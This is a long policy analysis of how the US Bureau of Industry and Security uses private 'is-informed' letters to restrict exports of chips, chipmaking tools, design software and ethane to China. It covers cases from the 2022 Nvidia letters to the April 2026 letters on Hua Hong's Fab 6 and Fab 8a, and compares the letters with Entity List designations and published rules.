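The association urged BIS to persuade allied governments to use their own is-informed powers, noting that Dutch and Japanese law already contained them. But it objected to another kind of private letter, in which BIS had reportedly authorized a year of exports to four foreign-owned factories in China. Companies shipping to those factories could not tell exactly what BIS had allowed, so the association asked for a public license instead.

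### Were the letters a stopgap?

A common explanation for these letters is that they stop buyers from stockpiling while officials write a rule. News of a planned restriction tends to leak, and Chinese customers would then order as much as they could before it took effect. A letter restricts sales by the most important suppliers in the meantime.

This fits the Nvidia letter well. BIS's chip controls took effect on October 21, two weeks after publication, and Nvidia's quarter ended on October 30. Without the letter, the company could have shipped most of the $400 million in planned sales, plus any rush orders, before it needed a license. The letter was useful even after BIS published the rule, because the two most important suppliers were already bound during the two weeks before the rule took effect.

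More direct evidence came a year later, in October 2023, when BIS announced tighter chip controls with a 30-day delay. Nvidia pressed to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the controls took effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2023). The government then told Nvidia that the controls applied to five of its products immediately. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) connected this with the 2022 letters, which had also restricted particular companies before the rest of the industry. The 2023 rule was already written, so BIS acted to prevent exports during the 30-day delay rather than to gain time for drafting.

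The explanation is weaker for chipmaking tools. Lam's disclosure gave Chinese factories about ten weeks' warning that Washington was tightening controls on advanced production. They could use that time to approach foreign suppliers, though not to stock up on the machines covered by the three American companies' letters. The letters probably prevented some stockpiling of American machines and encouraged some stockpiling of foreign ones, but the amounts are hard to estimate.

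The case for the letters as a way to prevent stockpiling is even weaker for SMIC. Earlier in September 2020, the Defense Department had said it was working with other agencies on whether to blacklist the company, and SMIC's shares fell 23 percent in a day on the news. SMIC was already stockpiling tools and parts, according to a Nikkei report relayed by CnTechPost (2020). The letters came after that warning and left unlisted American goods available for another twelve weeks.

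A person familiar with the negotiations gave Bloomberg a different account, saying the SMIC letters were a compromise between the Defense Department and the Commerce Department, which had the support of moderates in the administration. If so, at least some officials wanted the letters instead of a listing. The listing may have followed because the balance inside the government shifted, or because the administration had little time left. BIS listed SMIC in a batch of 77 parties about a month before President Trump left office, and Hughes Hubbard thought the batch might be an effort to clear out pending proposals.

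The stopgap explanation fits the 2022 chip letters better than it fits "is-informed" letters in general. The EAR do not require BIS to follow a letter with a public measure, and from 2023 onward BIS reversed some letters and left others private.

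## 2023 to 2025: letters as a frequent tool and a bargaining chip

### November 2024: a letter to TSMC

BIS can regulate many of the chips made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry, because TSMC makes them with American equipment. In October 2024 TSMC alerted the Commerce Department that a Huawei AI processor contained a chip it had made. Suppliers need a license to provide Huawei with such chips. The research firm TechInsights had found the chip by taking the processor apart, according to *U.S. ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of chips* (2024), a Reuters story in The Hindu.

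The chip matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. But other Chinese customers might also have been ordering chips for Huawei, so BIS sent TSMC an is-informed letter restricting a whole category of chips bound for China, those with 7-nanometer or more advanced designs that power AI accelerators and graphics processors. TSMC told the affected customers that it would suspend shipments from November 11. The halt would also give officials a chance to find out whether other companies were diverting chips.

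Neither BIS nor TSMC announced the letter. Ijiwei, a Chinese news site that covers the chip industry, reported the suspension on the Friday before it began, and an unnamed person then told Reuters about the letter. BIS was struggling to publish new rules at the time. Reuters reported that officials had drafted controls on chipmaking equipment and planned to add about 120 Chinese companies to the Entity List, but had missed an August target and several later ones.

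### The rule for foundries

On January 16, 2025, about nine weeks after the suspension began, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published what is often called the foundry due-diligence rule, which covers how foundries must check their customers. Companies had until January 31 to comply.

Under earlier guidance, a foundry had to investigate an order if the product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory used in AI chips. A dishonest customer could avoid this by, for example, ordering chips with 40 billion transistors each and hiring another company to put two of them in one package. The foundry would see 40 billion transistors, but the finished product would have 80 billion. The customer's contract might also prevent the foundry from examining the design, and even the design file might not make the chip's performance clear.

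The rule requires a foundry to presume that an advanced-node logic chip is a restricted AI chip. The foundry can overcome this presumption if, for example, BIS has approved the designer or the company that packages the chip. Until April 2026, a designer based in Taiwan or certain friendly countries could also qualify without individual approval if it had no Chinese parent and agreed to give the foundry information to report to BIS.

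In its background discussion of the rule, BIS mentions public requests for clearer guidance and persistent attempts at evasion, but not TSMC or its letter. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren told the head of BIS that the agency made the rule because Huawei had used a shell company to order potentially millions of advanced chips from TSMC. Both explanations could be true. The rule did more than repeat the TSMC letter, since it applied to every foundry and gave legitimate customers a way to keep ordering.

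It is not publicly known whether BIS withdrew the letter once the rule was in force. If it did not, TSMC had to follow both.

The rule also told foundries how to classify a chip, but the worldwide license requirement for chips in that class came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had published a day earlier. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Chinese companies still needed licensed suppliers under older controls, but Warren argued that a foundry could once again ship advanced chips to an unvetted intermediary in a country such as Singapore or Malaysia. BIS did not formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The same document imposed a license requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, and Morrison Foerster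 notes that it also narrowed the ways to overcome the foundry presumption.

### April 2025: Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 mainly for the Chinese market, and until April 2025 it could sell the chip there without a license. On April 9 the US government informed the company that it now needed one. Nvidia (2025) said in a securities filing that the requirement covered exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies with headquarters or a parent in those countries. On April 14 officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia disclosed it the next day.

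The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, one of the concerns in section 744.23. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story, quotes a group that thought this had already happened. The group believed the Chinese internet company Tencent had put H20s in a facility for training a large AI model, "very likely in breach of existing controls".

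BIS seems to have learned from its 2022 letter to Nvidia, whose two-part test had allowed substitute chips. The H20 letter covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how quickly a chip exchanges data with its memory), its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. Nvidia could not avoid the requirement just by reducing the chip's processing power.

Nvidia first estimated that the restriction would lead to $5.5 billion in charges. Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion for excess inventory and purchase commitments in the quarter that ended on April 27. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. With those shipments, the H20 would have accounted for about 15 percent of its revenue. Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion more in H20 sales the following quarter. In 2022, only about $400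 million of quarterly sales had been at stake.

On July 14, just over three months after the letter, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licenses would be granted. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 control "a negotiating chip" that the United States had used in trade talks with China in Geneva and London. A month earlier, he had told Congress that the agreement with China was not a "quid pro quo" and had cited the H20 control as evidence that the administration was tightening restrictions. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) reports both statements. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters, in remarks quoted by PC Gamer, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." China dominates the supply of the rare earth metals used in those magnets and had been restricting their export.

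Besides citing magnets, officials played down the importance of the H20. Bessent suggested that Huawei already had an equivalent chip, in which case a ban would mostly cost Nvidia sales. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, called the H20 "heavily deprecated". John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, disagreed, saying that the H20 was powerful and had helped Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek.

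The government kept the license requirement it had imposed by letter but granted some licenses in August 2025. President Trump had offered to allow the sales in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue, but Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said later that month that the government had not published a regulation setting out those terms. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia warned investors that a request for a share of its revenue could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay.

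The licenses made little difference to sales. In its next annual report, Nvidia said it had earned only about $60 million from the H20 under them. A 15 percent share of that would be about $9 million. Permission from Washington was not the only obstacle, and customers might not return when the restriction eased.

### The January 2026 rule on license reviews

The January 2026 rule that eased reviews of H200 sales to China also covered equivalent and less advanced chips. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip had to be below two limits, one on processing performance and one on memory bandwidth, and already be on sale in the United States. According to the Federal Register, the exporter also had to show that:

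- sales to China would not delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau would be no more than half of the shipments to American customers for use in the United States
- the buyer would screen its own customers, including those using the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory would test the chips before export.

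If Nvidia shipped 200,000 units of a chip to American customers, for example, it could send China at most 100,000 under this policy. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year.

The rule replaced private bargaining over similar sales with conditions that any company could read. It did not turn the H20 letter into a regulation, since it did not require every chipmaker to get a license for chips with the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. Its immediate commercial effect was small. The government approved small quantities of H200s for certain Chinese customers in February 2026, and in August Nvidia was still forecasting no revenue from data-center computing products in China.

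### May 2025: chip-design software

In late May 2025, BIS sent letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the three leading suppliers of electronic design automation (EDA) software, requiring each to get a license to sell it to China. Engineers use EDA software to lay out the billions of transistors on a chip and check that the circuit will work before they pay a foundry to make it.

Cadence disclosed that its letter, dated May 23, covered two categories of design software and technology whenever a party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. BIS had found an "unacceptable risk" of military use. Synopsys received its letter on May 29, shortly after announcing its quarterly results. Synopsys (2025) disclosed it the same day and withdrew its financial forecasts for the quarter and the year. Siemens confirmed that BIS had also contacted it.

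Chinese customers could keep using software already installed on their own computers, but suppliers could not send them updates or patches, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025). The firm called the letters a new use of the tool because they treated China itself as the risk, whereas BIS had traditionally named particular customers. This slightly overstates the change, since the 2022 letter to Nvidia also covered all of China. But that letter applied to two powerful chips and their successors, while the later letters covered everyday tools for a whole industry.

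A letter that Cadence received in November 2021 is a better example of the traditional use. According to a Justice Department court document, BIS had concluded that one customer, Central South CAD Center, might be a front for a Chinese military university. In May 2025 BIS applied the clause used in that letter, section 744.21(b), to every customer in China.

The timing suggests a link to the trade dispute. The United States and China had agreed to a truce in Geneva earlier in May, but Washington accused Beijing of continuing to delay rare earth exports. *London Calling*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the controls on design software, jet engines and ethane as a response to the delays. Trump and President Xi Jinping spoke on June 5, and negotiators met in London the following week. The US then agreed to remove certain export controls in return for easier access to Chinese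 rare earths.

On July 2 BIS told all three software companies that the requirements no longer applied. Cadence's letter had been in force for 40 days, and Synopsys had been under restriction for 34 (Synopsys, 2025). The companies immediately began restoring customers' access. Kirkland & Ellis had said in June that BIS might retract the letters if relations improved.

### Changing a restriction one letter at a time

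BIS sent another letter on May 23 to Enterprise Products Partners, a Texas pipeline company that loads ethane onto ships. Ethane is a gas used mainly to make ethylene, an ingredient of plastics, but BIS gave the risk of military use as its reason, according to the company's *Form 8-K* (2025). China bought about 46 percent of American ethane exports in 2024.

Enterprise published enough of its correspondence with BIS to show how quickly officials could adjust the restriction:

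| Date in 2025 | What BIS told Enterprise |
|---|---|
| May 23 | Ethane and butane for China need a license |
| June 1 | A new letter imposes a requirement covering ethane |
| June 3 | BIS intends to deny emergency permission for three ethane cargoes, totaling 2.2 million barrels |
| June 25 | Enterprise may load ships, sail to China and anchor, but not unload |
| July 2 | The license requirement is withdrawn |

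The June 25 letter, which the company attached to another *Form 8-K* (2025), is barely a page long and signed by one official. It let tankers wait off the Chinese coast while the two governments finished their deal. Somasekhar and Freifeld of Reuters reported that eight vessels were heading to China after BIS lifted the curbs.

Withdrawing the letters did not excuse earlier violations. BIS told Enterprise to keep its records, including records of shipments made while the requirement was in force, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025).

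### How often do letters become regulations?

Reuters reported in April 2026, in a story on Hua Hong carried by The Standard as *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, that the Trump administration had used is-informed letters "fairly often" but that the restrictions had not always become regulations. The 2025 cases support this, and Reuters probably understated the second point. BIS did not turn the H20, design-software or ethane letters into general license requirements. The TSMC letter did lead to a related rule, but the Biden administration issued both.

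It is harder to say how often BIS used letters. In May 2025, Reuters reported that the government had ordered "a broad swathe of companies" to stop shipping goods to China without a license (*US terminal operator warns its ethane, butane exports to China could fall*, Baird Maritime). Most of the letters that became public went to large companies whose investors needed to know about them. A small private supplier would have had less reason to disclose one. Even Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees BIS, was still asking the bureau for copies of letters about advanced chips in July 2026.

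Public restrictions continued alongside the letters in 2025. Miller & Chevalier count 143 additions to the Entity List that year, though there were none in the first half of 2026.

A letter that never becomes a rule isn't necessarily a misuse of the power. BIS had no reason to write a general regulation about Central South CAD Center, for example. The case for a rule is stronger when officials restrict a type of product for an entire country, because other sellers of that product should pose the same risk. On that basis, the May 2025 letters look more like temporary trade measures than the beginning of a lasting control.

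### Why letters are easy to trade away

BIS can end a restriction it imposed by letter by writing again to the same few companies, without amending the EAR or publishing an explanation of why the risk has become acceptable. It can also ease the restriction in stages, as it did with the ethane tankers, or keep the license requirement and start approving applications, as it did with the H20. This flexibility helps a negotiator who needs to offer a concession quickly and may want to withdraw it if the other side breaks its promise.

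Published rules can be negotiated away too. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to businesses at least 50 percent owned by those companies. Less than two months later it suspended this "Affiliates Rule" because of trade talks with China. A president can trade away a rule, but the suspension has to appear in the Federal Register, where Congress and competitors can see what the government gave up. After the July 2025 withdrawals, by contrast, Export Compliance Daily could not determine whether recent restrictions on aircraft equipment for China were still in force.

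The administration's defenders can reasonably argue that quick reversal is a merit. The May letters put pressure on Beijing when it was holding back materials that American factories needed, and they helped produce an agreement within weeks. A concession is worth more if the other side is confident of receiving it promptly. Quick reversal also limits the damage from a mistake, or from a control that no longer serves its purpose because the buyer can get the same product elsewhere. Synopsys knew which rules applied to it the day its second letter arrived, whereas BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in a press release but took 18 months to remove it from the regulations, leaving companies unsure which parts still applied.

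Critics worry about what other governments learn from these reversals. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official quoted by Export Compliance Daily, said China has tried for more than 40 years to make American national-security controls part of trade negotiations and has "finally succeeded". He also asked why allies should restrict their own sales of chipmaking equipment if Washington might trade its restrictions away.

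Even a short restriction can do lasting harm to the seller. A Chinese chip designer that lost its software updates for five weeks has a good reason to try a domestic supplier, even if the updates return. *Trump-supporter CEO calls out administration's ethane export ban to China* (Blum, 2025) quotes Enterprise's chief executive as saying that such actions "rarely hurt the intended target and often backfire".

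The legal basis for the letters is also a problem, because section 744.21(b) lets BIS restrict an export over an unacceptable risk of military use, not in response to slow magnet shipments from China. The administration could argue that Huawei's progress had changed the case for restricting the H20, but it offered no comparable explanation of why ethane or design software had become less dangerous between May and July. Either the risk was never serious enough to justify the letters, or the government accepted a serious risk in exchange for rare earths. Accepting that risk might be defensible, but officials would have to explain why, and private letters make it easy to avoid doing so.

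## The April 2026 letters on Hua Hong's Fab 6 and Fab 8a

### What Reuters reported on April 28

Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported on April 28, 2026, that the Commerce Department had sent the letters "last week", which would be April 20 to 24 if officials sent them on working days. Her report relied on two unnamed people, and nobody confirmed it on the record. The Commerce Department declined to comment, and Hua Hong, Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA did not immediately respond.

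According to the two sources, the letters went to "at least a handful of companies" and restricted shipments to two Hua Hong factories, Fab 6 and Fab 8a, which US officials believed might make China's most sophisticated chips. The sources said Lam, Applied Materials and KLA were "among those believed to have received a letter". Some later accounts left out "believed". FDD, for example, wrote the next day that the department had sent letters to all three, but it cited only the Reuters report. All three probably did receive letters, since BIS sent them similar ones in 2022. "At least a handful" suggests that other companies, not named in the reports, received them too.

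The restrictions covered "tools and other materials", but the report did not specify the other materials. They could include spare parts, gases, chemicals or blank wafers. A factory buys an etching machine once but uses up chemicals every day, so a letter that covered materials could interrupt production on an existing line, while one that covered only complete machines would mainly prevent expansion.

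BIS has not published the letters, so the provision they cite is unknown. Section 744.23(b) is the best guess, because it covers the concern about advanced chips that the sources described. But BIS used the military end-use clause, section 744.21(b), for its letters about SMIC in 2020 and chip-design software in 2025, and may have used it again. The choice might affect a toolmaker's chance of getting a license, because the case-by-case exception for items with an uncontrolled foreign equivalent is in section 744.23. The exact items covered, the review policy, and whether the letters expire are also unknown.

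One of the two sources said that American suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if they were equipping a new factory or one that was retooling for more advanced chips. The cost of an earlier plant allows a rough check. SHINE's *New wafer plant to tap demand* reported that Huali, Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business, was spending 38.7 billion yuan, then about $5.7 billion, on a Shanghai plant, apparently Fab 6, that was to make 40,000 wafers a month. At the same average cost, capacity for 3,000 wafers a month would cost about $430 million, including the building and any non-American machines. A 7-nanometer line would cost more for the same capacity, but losses in the billions still seem more likely if Fab 8a is a large new factory than if the letters only stopped a small line at Fab 6.

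KLA earned about $830 million in China in the quarter that ended March 31, or 24 percent of its revenue. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026) put China's share of recent revenue at about 35 percent for Lam and 30 percent for Applied Materials. These figures cover all Chinese customers, so the two factories can account for only part of this revenue.

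On the day of the report, Lam's shares fell 3.1 percent, KLA's 4.7 percent and Applied Materials' 5.8 percent. An updated version of the story, Reuters' *US Orders Halt on Chip Equipment Shipments to China's No. 2 Chipmaker* (2026), reported that Hua Hong Semiconductor, a listed company in the group, fell 4.29 percent in Shanghai on Wednesday. Neither the original story nor the update separates the effect of the letters from other influences on chip shares on those days. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reported that Hua Hong Semiconductor rose by the daily limit of 20 percent on May 25, after Huawei announced a chipmaking advance.

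### Two companies called Huali

Hua Hong is a state-owned group with several chipmaking companies. One of them, Hua Hong Semiconductor, probably does not own either of the factories in the letters. It listed its factories as numbers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9, all working at 40 nanometers or above, in a May 2026 reply to the Shanghai stock exchange's questions about an acquisition, *华虹半导体有限公司关于发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金暨关联交易申请的审核问询函回复* (2026). Fab 6 makes 28- and 22-nanometer chips, according to Huali's website.

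The company Hua Hong Semiconductor was buying is also called Huali, but it makes chips at 65/55 and 40 nanometers. Hua Hong Semiconductor told the exchange that another company in the group, which it called only "Company A", and that company's subsidiaries handled production below 40 nanometers. It separately listed the chipmaker Shanghai Huali Integrated Circuit Manufacturing, which is presumably one of those subsidiaries and may well run Fab 6. It also listed a chipmaker it called "Company B". Nothing in the reply connects either unnamed company with Fab 8a.

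Freifeld's sources said that the letters "also aim to prevent shipments to Huali". Outsiders cannot tell whether BIS named Huali as a company or only the two factories, though the recipients presumably can. The difference could affect Huali's older plant, Fab 5, which makes 40- to 55-nanometer chips. A toolmaker could keep supplying Fab 5 if BIS named only the two factories, but the plant might be covered if BIS named the company.

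### The report of 7-nanometer work

On March 16, about five weeks before the letters, Reuters reported that Huali was preparing a 7-nanometer process at its Shanghai plant. This would make the group the second Chinese chipmaker with that technology, after SMIC. Four unnamed people described the process, and three of them said Huawei was collaborating on it.

Other details came from only one or two sources each. One source said research at Fab 6 had begun in 2025 with help from domestic equipment suppliers, including the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. Two said Huali planned an initial capacity of a few thousand 7-nanometer wafers a month by the end of 2026. Another said Biren, a Chinese designer of graphics processors, was already using the line for tape-out, the step in which a chip designer sends a finished design to be made into a physical prototype. Biren had lost access to TSMC after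 the US government put it on a trade blacklist in 2023.

A few thousand wafers is a small amount for the group. At the end of 2025, Hua Hong Semiconductor and the business it was buying could together make the equivalent of about 254,000 12-inch wafers a month. But the new line could still matter to Huawei, because other sources in Freifeld's April report said Huawei planned to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong.

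Reuters could not determine how Huali had developed the process, which major equipment suppliers were involved, or how efficiently the line worked. Low efficiency could be a serious obstacle, since analysts told Reuters that SMIC still got relatively few good 7-nanometer chips from each wafer. The March report described a process under development, with production planned for later in the year. It did not establish that Fab 6 was already making 7-nanometer chips for sale, which affects how the existing export rules applied to the factory.

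### Why the existing rule may not have been enough

Section 744.23(a)(2) already restricted exports to Chinese factories that make advanced-node chips, so it is not obvious why BIS needed to send letters. BIS has not explained its decision, so the analysis below is an inference from the rule's wording and the reported facts.

The rule depends on both what the exporter knows and whether "production" of advanced-node chips "occurs" at the factory. If the factory makes chips but the exporter cannot tell whether they are advanced, only chipmaking equipment and certain other listed items need a license.

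Apart from the April 2026 letters, the EAR might not require a license to send Huali an American etching tool classified under 3B991, a category of less sensitive chipmaking equipment. According to Wiggin and Dana's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*, Applied Materials likewise needed no license for its exports to SMIC until September 2020, when it received a letter that covered 3B991 items.

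For most of Fab 6's life before the letter, a toolmaker had fairly good grounds for thinking that the plant made no advanced chips. The production described on Huali's website does not meet the advanced-node threshold.

When Huali began building the plant, SHINE reported that it would use "28-to-14-nanometer technology". But in January 2023 an analyst at the consultancy Omdia said in South China Morning Post's *Hua Hong Semiconductor gets state backing for US$6.7 billion wafer fab* that a Hua Hong subsidiary would not pursue its plans for 14-nanometer chips in Shanghai, partly because it could not get the tools.

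After the March 2026 report, a toolmaker could no longer rely on Huali's website. If it could not find out whether Fab 6 had begun advanced production, it needed a license for the etching tool, because 3B991 equipment is on the Commerce Control List. But toolmakers often have engineers in their customers' factories, and those engineers might have established that the 7-nanometer work was still experimental. The rule applies only once advanced "production" occurs, and the EAR's definition of "development" includes prototypes and pilot production. So a toolmaker with good evidence that Fab 6 had not gone beyond development could probably ship without a license, even if it knew about the 7-nanometer project.

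As soon as one line in the building started advanced production, an etching tool for an old 28-nanometer line there would also need a license. BIS guidance reproduced by the National Law Review describes a chip factory as "a building where the production at the restricted technology level occurs", so if Huali put the 7-nanometer line in a separate building, the older building might remain outside the rule.

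**Fab 8a before the letter.** Reuters's sources believed that this factory was still under construction. If so, it was not producing chips, so neither part of the rule, read literally, applied, and the toolmaker could ship the etching tool without a license. Even the part about uncertainty requires that chip production "occurs" at the factory.

Because "knowledge" also covers awareness that a future event is highly probable, BIS could reasonably reply that a toolmaker that expected Fab 8a to make advanced chips already needed a license. A toolmaker might have formed that expectation from its customer's technical specifications, since a chipmaker buys an etching tool for a particular process.

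Public sources would have been little help, since Fab 8a does not appear on Huali's website and Freifeld did not give its location. An older table in Evertiq's *China is beefing up its wafer capacity* lists a planned Huali "Fab8" in Wuxi with capacity for 40,000 wafers a month, but this may be a different project. The table also lists Fab 9 as Huali's, while Hua Hong Semiconductor lists it as its own.

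A toolmaker that received a letter needed a license to send the etching tool to either factory, assuming the letter covered that type of tool.

| Factory | Before the letter | After the letter, for a recipient | After the letter, for a company that did not receive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 6 | No license if the toolmaker had good evidence that advanced production had not begun; a license if it could not tell | License needed | Same test as before |
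| Fab 8a | Probably no license, unless the toolmaker had strong reason to expect advanced production | License needed | Same test as before |

The most persuasive reason for the letters is that the general rule is weakest while a chipmaker is equipping a factory. The chipmaker has to install the machines before it can produce anything, so if BIS can act only once advanced production "occurs", many of the machines it wanted to stop will already be in place. BIS can send an is-informed letter earlier, because it needs only an unacceptable risk that the factory will use the machines for advanced production.

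Hua Hong Semiconductor's reply to the exchange gives some support to this explanation. It said that chipmakers fix a factory's process node when they invest in it, and that moving below 40 nanometers takes coordinated advances in deposition, etching and lithography. The company was trying to show that it did not compete with its sister companies, so it had reason to emphasize the difficulty. But if moving from 28 to 7 nanometers is similarly demanding, Huali would probably need different or additional machines at Fab 6, and BIS could slow the project by blocking their shipment.

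The letters' inclusion of "other materials" may have closed another gap. Under the general rule, a supplier that could not tell whether Fab 6 made advanced chips needed no license to ship the fab an ordinary, unlisted chemical.

Some evidence also suggests that the government was already questioning toolmakers' judgments about their customers. In its first-quarter 2026 report, KLA told investors that US Customs and Border Protection had recently held up some of its products bound for China over questions about "the nature of the customer" or what the products could do. KLA did not name the customers, so these shipments may have had nothing to do with Hua Hong. Still, a letter about a particular factory would settle such questions in advance.

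The letters may have changed less than this analysis suggests. A cautious toolmaker may have stopped shipping to Fab 6 after the March report, or applied for a license on its own initiative. In that case, the letters mainly ensured that its less cautious competitors did the same, provided BIS had written to them too.

### Letters before a summit

The letters came while a trade truce that President Trump and President Xi had reached in South Korea in October 2025 was still in force. The two were due to meet in Beijing in May, and Freifeld noted that the letters could increase tension before the meeting.

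Officials may have wanted to stop the machine shipments before the summit, which might make a new restriction harder to impose. They may also have wanted something to trade, as in 2025, or they may simply have acted once they had enough evidence about the factories. The public evidence does not favor any of these explanations.

Congress was considering a more public approach at the same time. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had recently approved the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking equipment that, according to TrendForce, would name Hua Hong, SMIC and Huawei as restricted entities and press allied governments to match American controls. On April 25 China's commerce ministry warned that this and related bills would seriously damage the international trading order, as Xinhua's *China warns against US export control bills, vows to defend firms' interests* (2026) reported. The Commerce Department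 had probably sent its letters about Hua Hong by then, but they did not become public for another three days.

Beijing's public response to the letters was much milder. When a Reuters journalist asked about them at the foreign ministry's briefing on April 29, the spokesperson, Lin Jian, gave a two-sentence answer. He said that China had already made clear its position on American chip exports and hoped that the United States would keep supply chains "stable and unimpeded" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on April 29, 2026*, 2026). Lin did not mention Hua Hong or threaten retaliation.

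China reacted more strongly to a public measure in June, after the summit. When the US government added Chinese companies to its published list of "Chinese military companies", the commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use items to ten American entities and announced government procurement measures against 46 US companies (MOFCOM (2026)). The stronger reaction could mean that a private letter makes it easier for Beijing to avoid a confrontation, since there is no official document it has to answer. It could also be because the June measure was a different kind of restriction on different companies, or because China was holding back in April with the summit so close.

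### What secrecy achieved before and after the leak

The letters stayed out of the news for four to eight days. During that time, Hua Hong may not have known that it needed to look for other suppliers, unless one of the recipients told it. But the March report had already given it five weeks' warning that its 7-nanometer work might attract attention in Washington, so the delay probably added little surprise.

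The recipients presumably had to stop covered shipments as soon as they received their letters, so Hua Hong could not have rushed to buy more American machines from them even if it had known about the restriction. A published rule that took effect immediately would have prevented a last-minute rush just as well, without any secrecy.

The letters could also do little to hide American suspicions about Fab 6, which Reuters had already named in its March report. But the leak revealed that US officials were watching Fab 8a, which Huali did not list on its website, so if they wanted to keep that information from Hua Hong, they failed.

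The leak gave other American suppliers good reason to suspect that Fab 6 made advanced chips, so any that sold listed chipmaking equipment would need to resolve that suspicion or apply for a license. The leak may therefore have extended some of the letters' effect to companies that had not received one. But a news report is not a legal notice, and the letters' details remained private, so those companies could not look up which items BIS had restricted or whether it had included Huali's older plant. A careful supplier that held its shipment while it asked BIS could lose the sale to a competitor that decided advanced production had not yet begun.

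## The same two factories under an Entity List designation or a published rule

Instead of sending private letters, BIS could have restricted supplies to Fab 6 and Fab 8a by adding the companies that own them to the Entity List or by publishing a rule. The table compares the three methods, assuming that BIS used section 744.23(b) for its letters.

| | Is-informed letter | Entity List designation | Published rule |
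|---|---|---|---|
| Who it binds | The companies BIS writes to | Everyone who supplies the listed company | Everyone in the situation it describes |
| Who must agree | An authorized BIS official | A committee of four or five departments, by majority | BIS, usually after other departments clear the text |
| Notice to the factory's owner | None required | Publication | Publication |
| Speed | Can take effect the same day, even by phone | Vote due within 30 days, but no deadline for publication | No fixed timetable; can take effect on publication |
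| Precision | Chosen items for a chosen factory | A company, or occasionally an address | Usually a class of factories or items |
| Foreign-made tools | Only those already subject to the EAR | Can bring in some made with US technology | Can change which tools are subject to the EAR |
| Publicity | None required | Federal Register | Federal Register |
| Removal | BIS withdraws the letter | Unanimous committee vote, or a decision higher up | Another published rule |
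| Review | The recipient can apply for a license or appeal within BIS | The listed company can ask the committee to reconsider | The public can comment, usually after the rule takes effect |

The courts have little say over any of the three, because ECRA exempts them all from most of the Administrative Procedure Act.

### How a company gets onto the Entity List

BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* sets the test for a listing. The government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a foreign party has been involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The section gives five examples, including supporting terrorism and obstructing BIS's checks on how customers use American goods, but not making advanced chips. The examples are only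 illustrative, and in December 2024 BIS listed Chinese companies partly because they might be able to make advanced-node chips.

Both factories could probably meet this test. For Fab 6, BIS could cite the 7-nanometer work and Huawei's part in it, if its own evidence matched what Reuters reported. Fab 8a may still be under construction, but BIS would not have to wait for production to start, since a significant risk of future involvement is enough. The evidence may need to be slightly stronger than for a letter under section 744.23(b), which requires an unacceptable risk but does not mention specific facts.

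The End-User Review Committee makes the decision, following BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, the State, Defense and Energy Departments are members, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. Any member can propose a listing, which needs only a majority vote. The committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all members agree to wait. If four departments vote, the other three could in principle outvote Commerce. A department that loses the vote can appeal to two higher interagency bodies and then to the president.

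A final decision to list a company counts as every department's consent to publication, so the listing skips the interagency review that other changes to the EAR go through. BIS then drafts the entry for the Federal Register. Supplement No. 5 sets no deadline for this step, and the lack of one mattered in 2026.

The committee can also decide that BIS should inform suppliers individually instead of listing the company. Section 744.11 has its own is-informed clause, paragraph (c)(3), which is broader than those in the end-use controls because it uses the same grounds as a listing and doesn't require a concern about a particular end use. BIS may have relied on this clause for the Hua Hong letters. If so, the committee should have decided on them first, because section 744.11, unlike section 744.23(b), requires BIS to follow the committee's decisions.

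Entity List entries normally name companies, but the April letters apparently concerned two factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can list an address without a company's name only in limited circumstances, such as when several listed companies share the address or when BIS does not know who is there. For Fab 6, BIS would probably have to list the company that runs the plant, presumably Shanghai Huali Integrated Circuit Manufacturing. It would also have to identify Fab 8a's owner, which is not publicly known. Listing either company would also restrict supplies to any other plants it has.

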